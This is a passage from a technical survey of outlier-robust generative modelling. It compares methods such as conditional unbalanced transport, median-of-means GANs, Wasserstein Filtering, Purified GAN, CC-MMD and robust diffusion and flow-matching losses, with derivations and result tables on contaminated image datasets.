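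### Generating one class at a time

Outliers can matter more when a generator takes a class label as input, because it must learn a separate distribution for each class from less data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If 50 outliers are all labelled "cat", they make up 0.1 per cent of the training set but 1 per cent of the cat images. If outliers are spread evenly, they make up the same share of every class, though a small class may still get more than its share by chance.

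Yoon, Choi and Choi (2026), in *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps*, extend UOTM to this setting. Their model, CUOTM, relaxes the match between noise and data within each class but keeps the proportions of the classes fixed. It also forbids transport from one class to another. The losses are the same as UOTM's, except that both networks receive the label. (The derivation of the dual omits the constraint on class proportions, so the loss lets the amount of matched mass vary by class. The generator's output still has the right proportions, because the user supplies the labels.)

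Let class $k$ have share $p_k$, noise distribution $\eta_k$ and data distribution $\nu_k$, and let tildes mark the relaxed versions. The bound on the deviation becomes an average over classes:

$$\sum_k p_k\big[D_{\Psi_1}(\tilde\eta_k\|\eta_k)+D_{\Psi_2}(\tilde\nu_k\|\nu_k)\big]\le\tau\sum_k p_k\,W_2^2(\eta_k,\nu_k).$$

The bound limits the distance from the observed data, including outliers, so it guarantees accuracy rather than robustness. Distant outliers loosen the bound by increasing its right-hand side.

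Yoon and colleagues tested robustness only on two-dimensional data. The model receives a point's first coordinate as the condition and generates the second. The clean data formed two circles, and 1 per cent of the points were outliers in a surrounding ring. The table gives the Wasserstein distance (based on squared distances) between the output and the clean data. COTM is the same model with ordinary transport.

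| Outliers' distance from the centre | CUOTM | COTM |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.192 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.047 | 0.205 |

(The table omits the scale printed with the paper's contaminated results, which is probably a misprint because it would make them about a thousand times smaller than the clean ones.) The most distant outliers hardly affected CUOTM but more than tripled COTM's error. CUOTM was also more accurate than COTM on all four clean two-dimensional datasets. A flow model that needs 596 network evaluations per sample was more accurate than CUOTM on three of them, though negligibly so on one of the three.

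On CIFAR-10, CUOTM generates an image of a requested class with one network evaluation. Yoon and colleagues compared it with OT Bayesian Flow, which needs 100 evaluations. The last column is the average FID over the ten classes.

| Model | Evaluations | FID | FID within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTM | 1 | 33.04 | 65.66 |
| CUOTM | 1 | 5.30 | 15.55 |
| CUOTM with strengthening penalties | 1 | 3.71 | 13.44 |
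| OT Bayesian Flow | 100 | 4.10 | 14.98 |

Only the version with strengthening penalties beat the flow model. Yoon and colleagues suggest that COTM did badly because ordinary transport is sensitive to outliers, but they added no outliers to these images. Unstable training is at least as likely an explanation, given that the unconditional OTM reached an FID of 4.3. CUOTM is still sensitive to $\tau$ and did best at 0.0007. Yoon and colleagues list this sensitivity and the instability of adversarial training as its main limitations.

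## Medians, filters and labelled examples

A GAN can keep the full marginal constraint and still resist outliers if it trains on only some of the samples. It can train on a typical part of each batch, or a filter can delete suspicious samples before training starts. If someone has already checked and labelled part of the data, the loss can use those labels directly.

### Training on the median block

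Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues (2020), in *When OT meets MoM*, replaced the averages in the Wasserstein dual with medians of means. The procedure splits $n$ samples into $K$ equal blocks, averages the critic's scores within each block, and takes the median of the $K$ averages:

$$\mathrm{MoM}[D]=\operatorname*{median}_{1\le k\le K}\;\frac1B\sum_{i\in\text{block }k}D(x_i),\qquad B=\frac nK.$$

A batch of 60 samples from the running example might contain 57 from $N(0,1)$ and three outliers at 100. With the critic $D(x)=x$, the ordinary average of the critic's outputs is about 5. If the batch is split into 10 blocks of six and the outliers fall in different blocks, three blocks average about 17 and the other seven stay near 0. The median of the ten block averages is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth smallest, both of which come from clean blocks. This median is about 0.2 on average, slightly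 above zero because the contaminated blocks fill the top three places, and it would stay the same if the outliers moved to 1,000.

To train a network this way, the algorithm shuffles the samples into blocks, finds the block whose average is the median, and takes a gradient step using only that block. It reshuffles before every step, which helps it avoid poor local minima. In the example, only six of the 60 samples contribute to each update.

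Staerman and colleagues report that this loss made a WGAN more robust on contaminated CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but it came last in the later comparison by Nietert and colleagues.

### Why the guarantee needs vanishing contamination

Each outlier can contaminate at most one block, so three outliers require at least seven blocks to guarantee a clean majority. In general, the number of blocks $K$ must exceed $2\varepsilon n$, so each block must contain fewer than $1/(2\varepsilon)$ samples.

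The proof that the estimate converges to the true Wasserstein distance also requires the block size to grow without limit as the dataset grows. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, so Staerman and colleagues assume that the number of outliers grows more slowly than $n$. For example, a dataset of 10,000 samples might contain 100 outliers, and one of a million only 1,000. Their proof uses $K\approx\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,n$, which gives the block sizes in the last column.

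| Contamination fraction | Largest block that guarantees a clean majority | Block size in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 499 | 22 |
| 1% | 49 | 7 |
| 5% | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.6 |

When blocks are small, the median of their averages can differ from the mean score. If the critic's scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median over blocks of three is about 0.89, however many blocks there are. Small blocks can also cause rare clean images to be treated as outliers. A kind of image that makes up 5 per cent of the data is missing from 86 per cent of blocks of three, so if the critic gives it unusual scores, they affect the median as little as outliers do.

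The theory also assumes that the clean samples lie in a bounded region, while the outliers can be anywhere. Images satisfy this assumption, but the error bound grows with the region's diameter. One term of the bound, as printed, is at least $8(2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ times that diameter. Two distributions inside the region cannot be farther apart than its diameter, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.012 per cent, or six outliers in 50,000 images.

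### Filtering the data before training

Wasserstein Filtering, the method of Xu and colleagues, deletes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples before any generator exists. It keeps the subset that differs most from the full contaminated dataset:

$$\hat S=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\;W(\hat P_S,\tilde P_n),$$

where $\hat P_S$ gives equal weight to every sample in $S$. Maximising a distance may seem backwards, but the aim is to find the samples whose removal changes the dataset most. With data points at 1, 2 and 9 and $\varepsilon=1/3$, dropping the 9 moves the distribution by 2.5. Dropping the 1 moves it by 1.5 and dropping the 2 by 1.33, so the rule discards the 9.

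Unlike partial transport, the filter does not depend on a generator's output, and any type of model can train on the data it keeps.

Finding the best subset is computationally intractable for large datasets, so Xu and colleagues developed three approximations:

- **SinkMarg** removes each sample on its own, measures how far the distribution moves, and discards the samples with the largest effect. It can miss outliers that matter only as a group.
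- **SinkWF** gives every sample an adjustable weight of at most $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$ and increases the distance by gradient ascent. It then discards the samples with the lowest weights. It needs the distance between every pair of samples, which means 2.5 billion distances for 50,000 images.
- **SlicedWF** adjusts weights in the same way but projects the data onto random lines and averages the one-dimensional distances. This saves memory, though high-dimensional data require many more lines.

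Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the weight-based versions can average the results of several random starts.

Xu and colleagues prove the guarantee under their model of near and far outliers, in which $r$ is the furthest the clean distribution can move when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it is deleted. They show that the distance between the retained samples and the clean distribution is, on average, at most a constant multiple of $r$ plus the ordinary sampling error. Because the model assumes that the exact filter discards far outliers, the theorem mainly limits the harm from keeping near outliers and discarding clean samples. They also prove that no method can do much better, but only when the number of dimensions is at most of order $1/\varepsilon$. At 5 per cent contamination that is about 20 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

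The filter has its clearest advantage when outliers are not at the edge of the data. In one test, the clean points formed two concentric circles, and a cluster of outliers making up 15 per cent of the data sat between them. SinkWF had an AUC of 0.99. COPOD, which detects extreme values, had an AUC of 0.48 because it flagged clean points on the outer circle instead.

On 14 standard tables of real data, however, SinkWF's average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for COPOD and 0.79 for Deep Isolation Forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. SinkWF did especially badly on a dataset with only 0.03 per cent outliers, scoring 0.58 against 0.93 for Deep Isolation Forest. Removing so few points changes the distribution so little that ordinary variation among the clean points hides the effect.

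If $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the algorithm can sort the weights and cut at the largest gap. On those 14 tables, this lowered the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.71, and on one of them from 0.99 to 0.75, although Xu and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as negligible.

They also tested the filter on image generation, using a diffusion model and 70,000 MNIST digits. They contaminated images by masking a random quarter of each one. The table gives FID against the undamaged digits. The data in the first column contained no contaminated images, but the filters still discarded 5 per cent of the images.

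| Training data | No contamination | 5% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 12.45 | 17.23 | 21.13 |
| After SinkWF | 10.13 | 16.17 | 4.83 |
| After SlicedWF | 11.25 | 20.77 | 4.83 |

SlicedWF found nearly all the masked images at both contamination levels, with an AUC of 1.00. The diffusion model therefore trained almost entirely on clean digits both times, but its FID was 20.77 at one level and 4.83 at the other. The model trained on the complete clean dataset scored 12.45. The AUCs show that filtering removes the damaged images, but because the FIDs vary this much and have no margins of error, they do not show how much filtering improves generation.

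### Outliers that resemble generated images

In the earlier example, with clean data at 0, outliers at 10 and the generator at 9, partial transport keeps every outlier and discards clean data. *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (Fatras, 2022) points out that unbalanced transport can also give outliers near the generator more weight than clean samples.

Fatras's remedy is a classifier that learns to tell training images from generated ones. If it labels a training image as generated, the method treats that image as an outlier, sets its weight to 0 and shares the weight equally among the rest. An ordinary classifier fails at this because it memorises the outliers as training images. Fatras therefore penalises the classifier if its prediction changes when an image changes slightly. An outlier surrounded by generated images then tends to be labelled as generated too.

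He tested the method on CIFAR-10 with outliers that resembled the generator's output at the start of training. The classifier found all of them, and he then trained the GAN with the range penalty of Nietert and colleagues. The table gives inception scores, which are higher when a classifier recognises distinct and varied objects in the images.

| Outliers | WGAN-GP | Range penalty, best of four settings | Classifier and range penalty |
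|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.80 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 3.92 | 4.95 |
| 15% | 2.89 | 3.36 | 4.99 |

The outliers in this test suited the method. An untrained generator's images look nothing like photographs, so a classifier can easily separate the two. Once the generator produces realistic images, the same classifier would start to mistake clean photographs for generated ones. Fatras acknowledges that when the two distributions overlap, the method can give outliers more influence than they had before. It therefore works best as a filter at the start of training. Even then, it cannot detect outliers that look unlike both the photographs and the generator's early output, so the robust loss has to handle those.

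### Teaching the discriminator with known outliers

The Purified GAN of Tian and colleagues uses a second dataset that contains only outliers, drawn from the same contaminating distribution $Q$. It starts from the LSGAN. In the simpler version, the discriminator aims for 0 on the known outliers as well as on generated images, with weight $\lambda$ on the added term. The best discriminator is then

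$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)+\lambda Q(x)}.$$

In the running example, when the generator produces only clean data, setting $\lambda=1$ lowers the outliers' score from 1 to 0.05 and leaves the clean data's score unchanged. Tian and colleagues prove that the generator converges to the clean distribution as $\lambda$ grows without limit, provided the clean data and outliers do not overlap. In practice, a very large $\lambda$ would train the discriminator to score everything 0, so they used $\lambda=1$.

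The other version needs neither condition but does need $\varepsilon$. Its discriminator aims for a third value on the known outliers,

$$d=\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

This choice makes the best discriminator flat when the generator produces exactly $P$. Its score is then

$$D^*(x)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)P(x)+(\varepsilon+d)Q(x)}{(2-\varepsilon)P(x)+(1+\varepsilon)Q(x)}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}$$

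at every $x$, whether clean or outlying, so nothing pulls the generator towards the outliers. Under the ordinary GAN loss, the discriminator becomes flat only when the generator copies the contaminated data. The known outliers therefore change which generator is optimal, something that neither learned weights nor partial transport achieves. Small errors in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ had little effect on the results.

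Tian and colleagues tested both versions with 40 per cent contamination and a set of known outliers a fifth the size of the training set. They compared both versions with a two-stage method that uses the known outliers to train a classifier, removes the images it flags, and trains an LSGAN on the rest. The table gives the average FID over ten runs.

| Dataset | LSGAN | Classifier, then LSGAN | Purified GAN | Purified GAN given $\varepsilon$ |
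|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.9 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 34.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.5 | 26.4 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 49.3 | 44.8 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 52.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, though each run used different categories. The MNIST result is better than the plain LSGAN's 14.0 without contamination, so the known outliers may do more than cancel the contamination, for example by giving the discriminator extra examples to learn from.

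### Correcting the loss with a random audit

Gligić and Farahi instead check a random part of the training set and use the results to correct the loss. Their method, CC-MMD, estimates the maximum mean discrepancy between the generator's output and the clean data alone. The generated samples take the place of the clean reference sample, so training requires no separate clean dataset.

Let $I_j$ be 1 if training sample $x_j$ is clean and 0 if it is an outlier. Let $s_j$ be its rough score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate that it is clean, and let $L$ be the random subset of $m$ samples out of $N$ for which an auditor finds the true $I_j$. The method then estimates the sum of any quantity $g$ over the clean samples as

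$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}I_j\,g(x_j)\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j\,g(x_j)+\frac Nm\sum_{j\in L}(I_j-s_j)\,g(x_j).$$

The first term on the right uses only the scores, and the second corrects it using the audited samples. Setting $g=1$ estimates the number of clean samples. Suppose that the scores of 10,000 images add up to 5,000, and that an audit of 1,000 of them finds 400 clean images, while the scores of those 1,000 add up to 500. The correction is $10\times(400-500)=-1{,}000$, so the estimate becomes 4,000.

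The average of the right side over all possible audits equals the left side exactly, even if the scores are worthless, because each sample has the same chance $m/N$ of being audited. The kernel sums over pairs of clean samples need a similar correction. The final estimate is a ratio of these sums, which introduces a small bias, but its error relative to the estimate from perfect labels shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

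The correction gives audited samples a large influence. With a tenth of the data audited and a score of 0.5, an audited clean image has a weight of $0.5+10\times0.5=5.5$, and an audited outlier has a weight of $0.5-10\times0.5=-4.5$, which pushes the generator away from it. With a Gaussian kernel and perfect labels, the MMD between the true distributions is zero only if the generator produces the clean distribution, so here too copying the outliers is not optimal.

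For their image tests, Gligić and Farahi used 10,000 images, 60 per cent of them outliers, and audited 1,000. They trained a flow model, which transforms noise through a series of invertible steps, and a convolutional generator with no discriminator. The table gives the average FID over five runs, computed with a small digit classifier instead of Inception, so the values are not comparable with those from other studies.

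| Model and loss | K-MNIST outliers | Omniglot outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Flow model, ordinary MMD | 203.7 | 564.2 |
| Flow model, CC-MMD | 118.8 | 125.0 |
| Convolutional generator, ordinary MMD | 160.6 | 444.1 |
| Convolutional generator, CC-MMD | 139.6 | 138.7 |
| Convolutional generator, GAN loss | 114.7 | 745.7 |

With K-MNIST outliers, the GAN had the best FID, but CC-MMD came much closer to the clean digits in squared MMD (0.0012, against 0.0272 for the GAN). That measure favours a method trained on MMD. With Omniglot outliers, the GAN's results varied greatly between runs.

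Gligić and Farahi also compared CC-MMD with a simpler method, training a classifier on the audited images and deleting the outliers it flags. For the flow model with Omniglot outliers, squared MMD was 0.132 after deletion and 0.0019 with CC-MMD. But they deliberately weakened the classifier by reversing a quarter of its training labels, while CC-MMD used the true ones. With the true labels, the classifier's AUC was 0.995 for K-MNIST and 1.000 for Omniglot, so deleting the images it flagged would probably have worked well too.

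### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Information beyond the contaminated data | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means | An upper limit on the number of outliers | Most blocks contain no outliers |
| Wasserstein Filtering | $\varepsilon$, or a clear gap in the weights | Removing the outliers changes the data most |
| Fatras's classifier | Samples from the untrained generator | Outliers resemble these samples and clean data do not |
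| Purified GAN | A set of known outliers | Outliers and clean data do not overlap |
| Purified GAN with a third target | Known outliers and $\varepsilon$ | The known outliers represent all those in the data |
| CC-MMD | True labels for a random subset | Enough clean samples remain |

Labelling takes effort, and known outliers can be the hardest examples to collect. For 10,000 images with 40 per cent contamination, the set of known outliers that Tian and colleagues used in their main comparison would contain 2,000 images. Someone checking images at random would have to examine about 5,000 to find them, and would also identify about 3,000 clean ones. At 5 per cent contamination, the dataset contains only 500 outliers, so most of the 2,000 would have to come from elsewhere.

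Anyone who has checked a random sample can also train on its clean images alone. Gligić and Farahi compared this with CC-MMD, using the flow model and K-MNIST outliers and again auditing 1,000 of 10,000 images. CC-MMD gave a lower squared MMD at contamination levels up to 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, training on the roughly 200 clean audited images did better, with 0.0023 against 0.0037 for CC-MMD.

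The audited data did even better in a test that used concrete's ingredients to predict its strength after 28 days. The outliers were samples tested within seven days, when concrete is weaker. The audit covered a fifth of the data and found about 60 clean samples. A network trained on those alone had a squared error of about 0.37 at every contamination level. CC-MMD's error was about 0.15 with no outliers, but rose to 0.47 at 50 per cent contamination and 0.58 at 60 per cent. CC-MMD was more accurate in a simpler regression with 40 per cent contamination. Its average error in the fitted line's parameters was 0.110, compared with 0.169 for the audited data alone.

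The unaudited data become less useful as contamination rises, because a smaller share of the samples is clean and the correction adds more noise. GAN experiments commonly use contamination levels of 5 to 20 per cent. Most of the unaudited images are clean at those levels, so discarding them would waste far more clean data than it would at higher contamination.

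## Robust losses in diffusion and flow models

Most of the methods described so far influence the generator through a discriminator, which diffusion and flow-matching models don't have. These models learn by regression. They predict a known quantity from a noisy input, and training reduces the prediction error. Each training sample therefore has its own error, which should make outliers easier to find and discount. Several papers have tried this, often by changing only a line or two of the loss.

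### Generating by regression

Flow matching pairs a training image $x$ with a vector $z$ of Gaussian noise, picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t=(1-t)z+tx.$$

As $t$ rises, $x_t$ moves in a straight line from noise to image with velocity $x-z$. The network $v$ receives only $x_t$ and $t$, and training minimises its squared error in predicting that velocity:

$$\mathbb E\,\|v(x_t,t)-(x-z)\|^2.$$

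To generate an image, a program draws new noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Diffusion models work similarly, but their networks are usually trained to predict the noise added to an image.

Paths between many pairs of noise and image pass through the same point $x_t$, and the squared error there is smallest when the model predicts the average of their velocities. Following these averages turns the noise into exactly the observed distribution, a standard result that Heilmann and Ochs (2026) take as their starting point in *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching*. As with the original GAN loss, the ideal model therefore reproduces outliers as often as they occur in the training data. Pierret, Hurault and colleagues (2026) study the ideal flow for a finite training set in *Tessellations of Semi-Discrete Flow Matching*. This flow divides the noise into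 regions and carries each region to one training point, so an outlier has its own region like any other sample.

The squared loss of a diffusion model is also vulnerable to outliers. *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss* (Khrapov, Popov and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with suitable weights, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data. Minimising it therefore approximates maximum likelihood estimation, which distant outliers can distort without limit.

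### From a mean to a median

Heilmann and Ochs remove the square from the flow-matching loss:

$$\mathbb E\,\|v(x_t,t)-(x-z)\|.$$

The best prediction is then the geometric median of the possible velocities, the point with the smallest average distance to them. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. For velocities of 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4 and the median is 2. If the 9 becomes 900, the mean rises to 301 but the median stays at 2.

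What matters for the median at $x_t$ is the posterior probability $\gamma$ that this particular mixture of noise and image came from an outlier. At $t=0$ the input is pure noise, so $\gamma$ equals the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Later it approaches 1 near the outliers and 0 near clean images far from them. Where $\gamma<1/2$, Heilmann and Ochs prove that contamination shifts the predicted velocity by at most

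$$\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{1-2\gamma}\,C,$$

where $C$ is the average distance of the clean velocities from their own median. The factor in front of $C$ is 2.1 for $\gamma=0.05$, 3 for 0.25 and 11 for 0.45, and at one half the protection ends. Under the squared loss, the shift is $\gamma$ times the distance between the average outlier velocity and the average clean one, which has no upper limit for a given $\gamma$. The median is not always better, because an outlier close to the clean data may move the mean less than the median.

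A limit on the velocity error does not by itself limit the number of outliers generated. Heilmann and Ochs work that number out for a simple case, with all clean data at 0 and all outliers at one point $b$. Only two velocities are possible at any $x_t$, and their geometric median is the more probable one. A sample therefore heads for 0 unless $\gamma$ passes one half along the way. On the straight path from $z$ to 0, the log-odds that the sample came from an outlier are

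$$-\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+s\|b\|r-\tfrac12\|b\|^2r^2,\qquad r=\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $s$ measures how far $z$ lies in the direction of $b$. For positive $s$ this peaks at $\tfrac12s^2-\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which does not depend on the distance $\|b\|$. Only noise with $s$ above $\sqrt{2\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$ ends up at the outlier. Since $s$ is a standard Gaussian number, this gives the share of outliers in the output:

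| Outliers in the data | Output with squared distance | Output with plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 18.4% |

The distance to the outliers affects only the time at which a sample turns towards them. At 5 per cent contamination, a sample just beyond the threshold turns at about $t=0.02$ if the outliers are at 100 and at about $t=0.7$ if they are at 1.

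This result is stronger than those for learned weights or partial transport, because a model that copies the contaminated data no longer minimises the loss. Heilmann and Ochs partly extend it to more realistic data. If the clean data lie in a ball of radius 1 and all outliers sit at one sufficiently distant point, the output is closer to the clean distribution in Wasserstein distance than the contaminated data are. Heilmann and Ochs assume, without proving it in general, that the median velocities define a path that a sample can follow.

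A model trained with a robust loss may no longer reproduce clean data exactly. The calculation above uses only the sizes of the two groups, so the 5 per cent at $b$ shrink to 0.8 per cent of the output even if they are legitimate. The model can still recover the data exactly in special cases, such as Gaussian data, where the mean and the median velocity coincide everywhere. More generally, the average squared gap between the mean and the median velocity is at most the smallest achievable squared loss, so the two are close when the velocity is easy to predict.

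### Plain distance on contaminated photographs

On clean CIFAR-10, the change did not worsen FID, which averaged 3.50 over three runs with the plain distance and 3.70 with the squared one. Heilmann and Ochs then contaminated the photographs in seven ways, keeping the network and every other training setting the same. Each cell gives FID against the clean photographs, with the squared distance first and the plain distance second.

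| Contamination | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced by uniform noise | 9.69 / 6.82 | 19.16 / 12.21 | 29.73 / 19.40 |
| Gaussian noise added | 3.79 / 3.51 | 4.92 / 4.17 | 6.72 / 5.31 |
| Scattered pixels set to black or white | 4.45 / 3.92 | 6.49 / 5.00 | 9.44 / 6.65 |
| Square patch of noise | 3.98 / 3.68 | 4.61 / 4.10 | 5.49 / 4.70 |
| Light and dark inverted | 3.96 / 3.66 | 4.84 / 4.37 | 6.06 / 5.52 |
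| Gaussian blur | 4.58 / 5.09 | 6.18 / 7.98 | 8.84 / 11.85 |
| Motion blur | 4.45 / 4.71 | 6.13 / 7.18 | 8.48 / 10.40 |

The plain distance did better on the first five kinds at every level and worse on both kinds of blur. Some of the gains are too small to credit to robustness. At the 5 per cent level, FID improved by about 0.3 for added noise, patches and inversion, hardly more than the 0.2 improvement on clean data.

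The plain distance helps most clearly when the outliers are whole images of noise. With it, 15 per cent noise images did about as much damage as 10 per cent did with the squared distance. If FID here depends mainly on how many noise images the model generates, the plain distance removed about a third of them, whereas the two-point calculation predicts a reduction of four-fifths. The difference may arise because noise images are spread out rather than gathered at one point, and because a trained network only approximates the ideal velocities.

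Heilmann and Ochs suggest that the method fails on blur because blurred photographs are too close to the clean ones. The loss may also contribute. Under the squared distance, a sample's influence on the prediction grows with its error, while under the plain distance every sample has equal influence. The plain distance therefore gives more weight to samples with small errors than the squared distance does, and blurred images probably have small errors because they contain little fine detail to predict.

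The experiment is also an easier test than training on a real contaminated collection. Each time the program used an image, it chose again whether to corrupt it. Training made about 1,024 passes through the data, so at 5 per cent contamination the network trained on each photograph about 50 times corrupted and more than 970 times intact. In a scraped collection, the same files are bad on every pass, so the network has more chance to memorise them.

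### Huber, trimmed and exponential losses

The Huber loss is a compromise between the two distances. For an error $r$ in one coordinate and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$\tfrac12r^2\ \text{ if }|r|\le\delta,\qquad \delta\big(|r|-\tfrac12\delta\big)\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

When all errors are below the threshold, the loss equals the squared loss, so training keeps its usual guarantee. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) relies on this when it applies flow matching to the internal activations of language models, which contain extreme values.

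Khrapov and colleagues used a smooth version of the Huber loss in diffusion models. Their threshold is low when the image is mostly noise, where they consider the model most vulnerable, and higher when fine detail matters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on seven small image collections after replacing 45 per cent of each with unrelated pictures. In five of the seven collections, contamination reduced the output's similarity to the clean images less with this loss than with the squared loss. In the other two, contamination barely reduced similarity even with the squared loss.

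In *RDDPM*, Moradi and Paynabar (2025) built two robust losses for a diffusion model that finds defects in photographs of manufactured objects. One applies the Huber loss to the predicted noise. The other is a trimmed loss, which keeps only the smallest errors in each batch, much as partial transport leaves out the highest-scoring data. The trained model adds noise to a photograph, removes it, and marks where the result differs from the original.

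In the main test, about a fifth of the training images had defects. The AUC for identifying defective pixels was 0.78 with the robust model and 0.76 with the ordinary one. For types of defect absent from training, it was 0.71 and 0.69. The robust model had a larger lead over DiffusionAD, another diffusion-based detector, on two textures with artificial damage in 20 per cent of the training patches, scoring 0.57 against 0.49 on carpet and 0.64 against 0.56 on metal grids. However, the two detectors differ in more than their loss, and the robust one also did better without contamination. All these results use the Huber loss with $\delta=0.2$, and the paper gives none for the trimmed loss.

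Trimming is also harder in a diffusion model than in a GAN, because the diffusion model's error depends on the noise level as well as the image. Faint noise is hard to predict even in a clean photograph. Unless the loss corrects for this, trimming may discard the low-noise steps, where the model learns fine detail, instead of the outliers.

Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, derive their loss from f-divergences. Each denoising step compares two Gaussians with the same covariance, the correct one and the model's. Every f-divergence between such Gaussians depends on a single number,

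$$m=w_t\,\|z-\hat z\|^2,$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted noise and $w_t$ depends only on the noise level. KL gives $m$ itself, the ordinary loss. The squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, gives

$$4\big(1-e^{-m/4}\big).$$

Compared with the ordinary loss, this one multiplies a sample's gradient by $e^{-m/4}$, which is 0.78 at $m=1$, 0.37 at $m=4$ and 0.08 at $m=10$. Unbalanced transport with a KL penalty weights real images by an exponential of the same shape, using the potential instead of the error. The weights of the third option, the negative exponential divergence, fall slightly faster.

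These losses were tested on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of noise patches, blur, scattered bad pixels and contrast changes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the FID over three runs.

| Contamination | KL (ordinary loss) | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
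| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

The robust losses do better on average, but the results vary too much between runs to be conclusive. At 30 per cent, the 15.5-point advantage of the negative exponential divergence is smaller than its standard error, which is about 20 points if the runs are independent.

Li and Dong also report that both of their losses substantially outperform standard robust losses. At 30 per cent contamination, FID was 56.2 for Hellinger and 55.1 for the negative exponential, against 94.0 for Huber and 90.5 for a capped squared loss. That comparison used one run of each loss, with untuned thresholds for the two standard ones. Hellinger averaged 91.9 over three runs, so if the 56.2 is from one of them, the other two averaged about 110, worse than Huber's single result.

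### A running score for each image

A single error is a noisy guide to whether an image is an outlier, because it depends on the random noise and time as well as the image. Kurucu and colleagues therefore store a running average of each training image's squared error. For the first quarter of training all images have weight 1. After that, an image with running score $S$ has weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(S-q)/\tau}},$$

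where $q$ is the 70th percentile of all the scores and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight drops. The loss remains a squared error, multiplied by this weight. They also sample late times more often, with density $2t$, because corrupted images stand out more there.

A simple case suggests why. Take a photograph with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, and suppose the network even knows the photograph underneath. It still can't tell how much of the graininess in $x_t$ belongs to the image and how much to $z$. Its smallest possible squared error per pixel is

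$$\frac{\sigma^2}{t^2\sigma^2+(1-t)^2}.$$

For $\sigma=0.6$ this rises from 0.36 at $t=0$ to 1.06 at $t=0.5$ and 1.19 at $t=0.9$. Without the added noise it would be zero at every $t$. The error on a noisy image therefore stays high no matter how well the network has learned that image.

Kurucu and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, either with Gaussian noise of this strength or by setting 15 per cent of the pixels to black or white. Both are harsher than the corresponding tests by Heilmann and Ochs. FID on clean training data was 2.67.

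| Loss | Gaussian noise | Black and white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 73.17 | 64.73 |
| Huber, $\delta=1$ | 67.02 | 58.46 |
| Absolute error, summed over pixels | 24.56 | 15.82 |
| DeepGUM | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| Running score, $\tau=0.001$ | 2.94 | 3.61 |
| Running score, $\tau=0.01$ | 2.91 | 4.36 |

DeepGUM is an older regression method, adapted here to weight each image by how well a Gaussian fitted to the low errors explains its score. Like the running score, it keeps a running average for each image. The large gap is therefore between methods that accumulate evidence about an image and methods that use one error at a time. The running score came close to the clean result and added less than 1 per cent to training time.

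In a two-dimensional test, the clean points formed spirals and a compact cluster of outliers lay some distance away. The 2-Wasserstein distance to the clean data was 1.20 with the squared loss, 1.16 with the absolute error, 1.24 with Huber and 0.43 with the running score. By the median argument, the absolute error should help most against this kind of contamination, yet it barely helped. That loss takes a median in each coordinate separately, and the cluster may have been too close for a theorem about distant outliers to apply.

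### Denoising error in place of a discriminator score

The prediction error in these models has the same role as the discriminator's score in a GAN. The table compares the main methods. Its last column is partly inference because few of these cases have been tested.

| Method | Score | Effect of a high score | Outliers it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN with learned weights | Critic's output | Weight falls to zero | Those near the generator's output |
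| WGAN with range penalty | Critic's output | Scores level off at a maximum | Those near the generator's output |
| Flow with plain distance | Velocity error | Influence stops growing | Blurred images |
| Diffusion with Hellinger loss | Scaled noise error | Weight falls exponentially | Images that are easy to denoise |
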